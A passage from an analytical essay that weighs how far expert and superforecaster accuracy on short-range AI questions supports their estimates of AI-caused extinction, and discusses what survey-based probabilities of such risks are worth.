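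How much this should raise our trust in the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. They aren't independent, because a general jump in AI ability would raise all four results together. If we treat them as one event and take the typical ratio between the columns, the experts' forecasts come out ahead by about 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the advantage would be about 65 to 1.

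The tournament's climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts on each subject expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general tendency among people who work on a technology to expect fast progress, rather than special insight into AI.

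Across all 38 resolved questions, the typical individual in either group did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's number, at least for short-range questions.

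Experts have continued to underestimate AI since then. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. However, there were only 15 hard problems, according to a note below the article, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, so the advance was smaller than the scores imply.

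In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model by the AI company Anthropic. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was just short of the other two.

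### Does a good short-range record carry over to extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on resolved short-range questions with their estimates of each long-term risk, including extinction, and found correlations close to zero.

Accuracy could still be relevant. The scores are based on 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, so they are noisy measures of forecasting skill, and noise makes any real correlation look smaller. A link could emerge when more of the tournament's 172 questions resolve in 2030. One of these is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

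Still, the two kinds of prediction probably take different skills, so someone could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and very bad at predicting extinction. Predicting a benchmark score mostly requires judging how fast AI improves, while predicting extinction also requires judging what goals advanced systems will have, whether people could stop them, and how governments would react.

Tetlock and colleagues provide some of the only evidence on very long forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists predicted which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise hadn't helped in the short run. So long-range skill can exist, but someone who has it on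 one subject may not have it on another.

Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly but not too rarely. Forecasters could study decades of earlier cases, which they can't do for human extinction because it has never happened. A single rare event could also have erased the specialists' advantage, which disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022.

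### Are the numbers worth using?

Some people think that no amount of care could make such probabilities meaningful. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues quote the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities "of no real value" without plenty of reliable data, and the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of some future events that "we simply do not know". The table strongly supports this view, because a government would treat extinction as an emergency if it took the public's 5% literally, but would ignore it if it took 1 in 15 million literally.

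There is also a specific problem with very small estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability only holds if the argument behind it is sound. In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the true estimate is

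0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in a million,

which is a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

The same reasoning makes the public's median of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI hard to defend. A person who admits a 1% chance that she has misjudged the matter, and a 1% risk of extinction if she has, should say at least 1 in 10,000. Both 1% figures are guesses, so they don't show that the 2% people gave when answering in percentages is right. But the calculation suggests that anyone who means 1 in 30 million literally is claiming to be very sure about something she has probably considered only briefly.

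One reason to use the numbers is that noisy answers can be accurate on average. Hudomiet and Willis (2013), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, found that the survival chances people stated in the 2002 Health and Retirement Study matched later deaths very well, even though people in that survey round heavily and often write 50%. But people have much better evidence about their own survival than about humanity's.

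Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 percentage forecasts about world politics and sorted them into a few broad categories, like those behind the words "likely" and "unlikely". The coarser versions were consistently less accurate, so the exact numbers had contained real information. Words can also be misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military chiefs privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success but wrote that it had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy took as encouragement. This evidence justifies asking for numbers when forecasters can learn from their mistakes, which they can't do with extinction.

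A more modest defence is that surveys can reveal rankings, trends and differences between groups, even though their estimates of the level of risk are unreliable. The table supports some of these uses better than others.

Rankings of dangers are fairly reliable. Switching from percentages to odds enormously lowered the median estimates for extinction from AI and from all causes, but the AI median stayed at roughly half the all-causes median. Rankings of arguments are unreliable because the differences are small relative to the noise. In Grace and Young's poll, with 45 readers per text and the illustrative noise, each text's average change has a standard error of nearly 3 points, more than twice the average effect they were trying to rank.

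Trends are usable if the question and format stay the same, because a constant bias cancels out when we subtract one year's answer from the next. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, so opinion probably did change between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, even if neither date is very reliable. Because respondents round their answers, the median can still jump when opinion has barely changed. The median extinction estimate among AI researchers doubled in the following survey while the mean rose by only 2 points, so a trend in medians should always be reported with the mean or the share of answers above some threshold.

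A difference between two groups is convincing only if both answered the same questions in the same format. That rules out most comparisons between the public and AI researchers, who have usually answered questions about different events. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament met this condition, and the eightfold gap between their medians is too large to be random noise. The gap might still have been larger or smaller if both groups had answered in odds.
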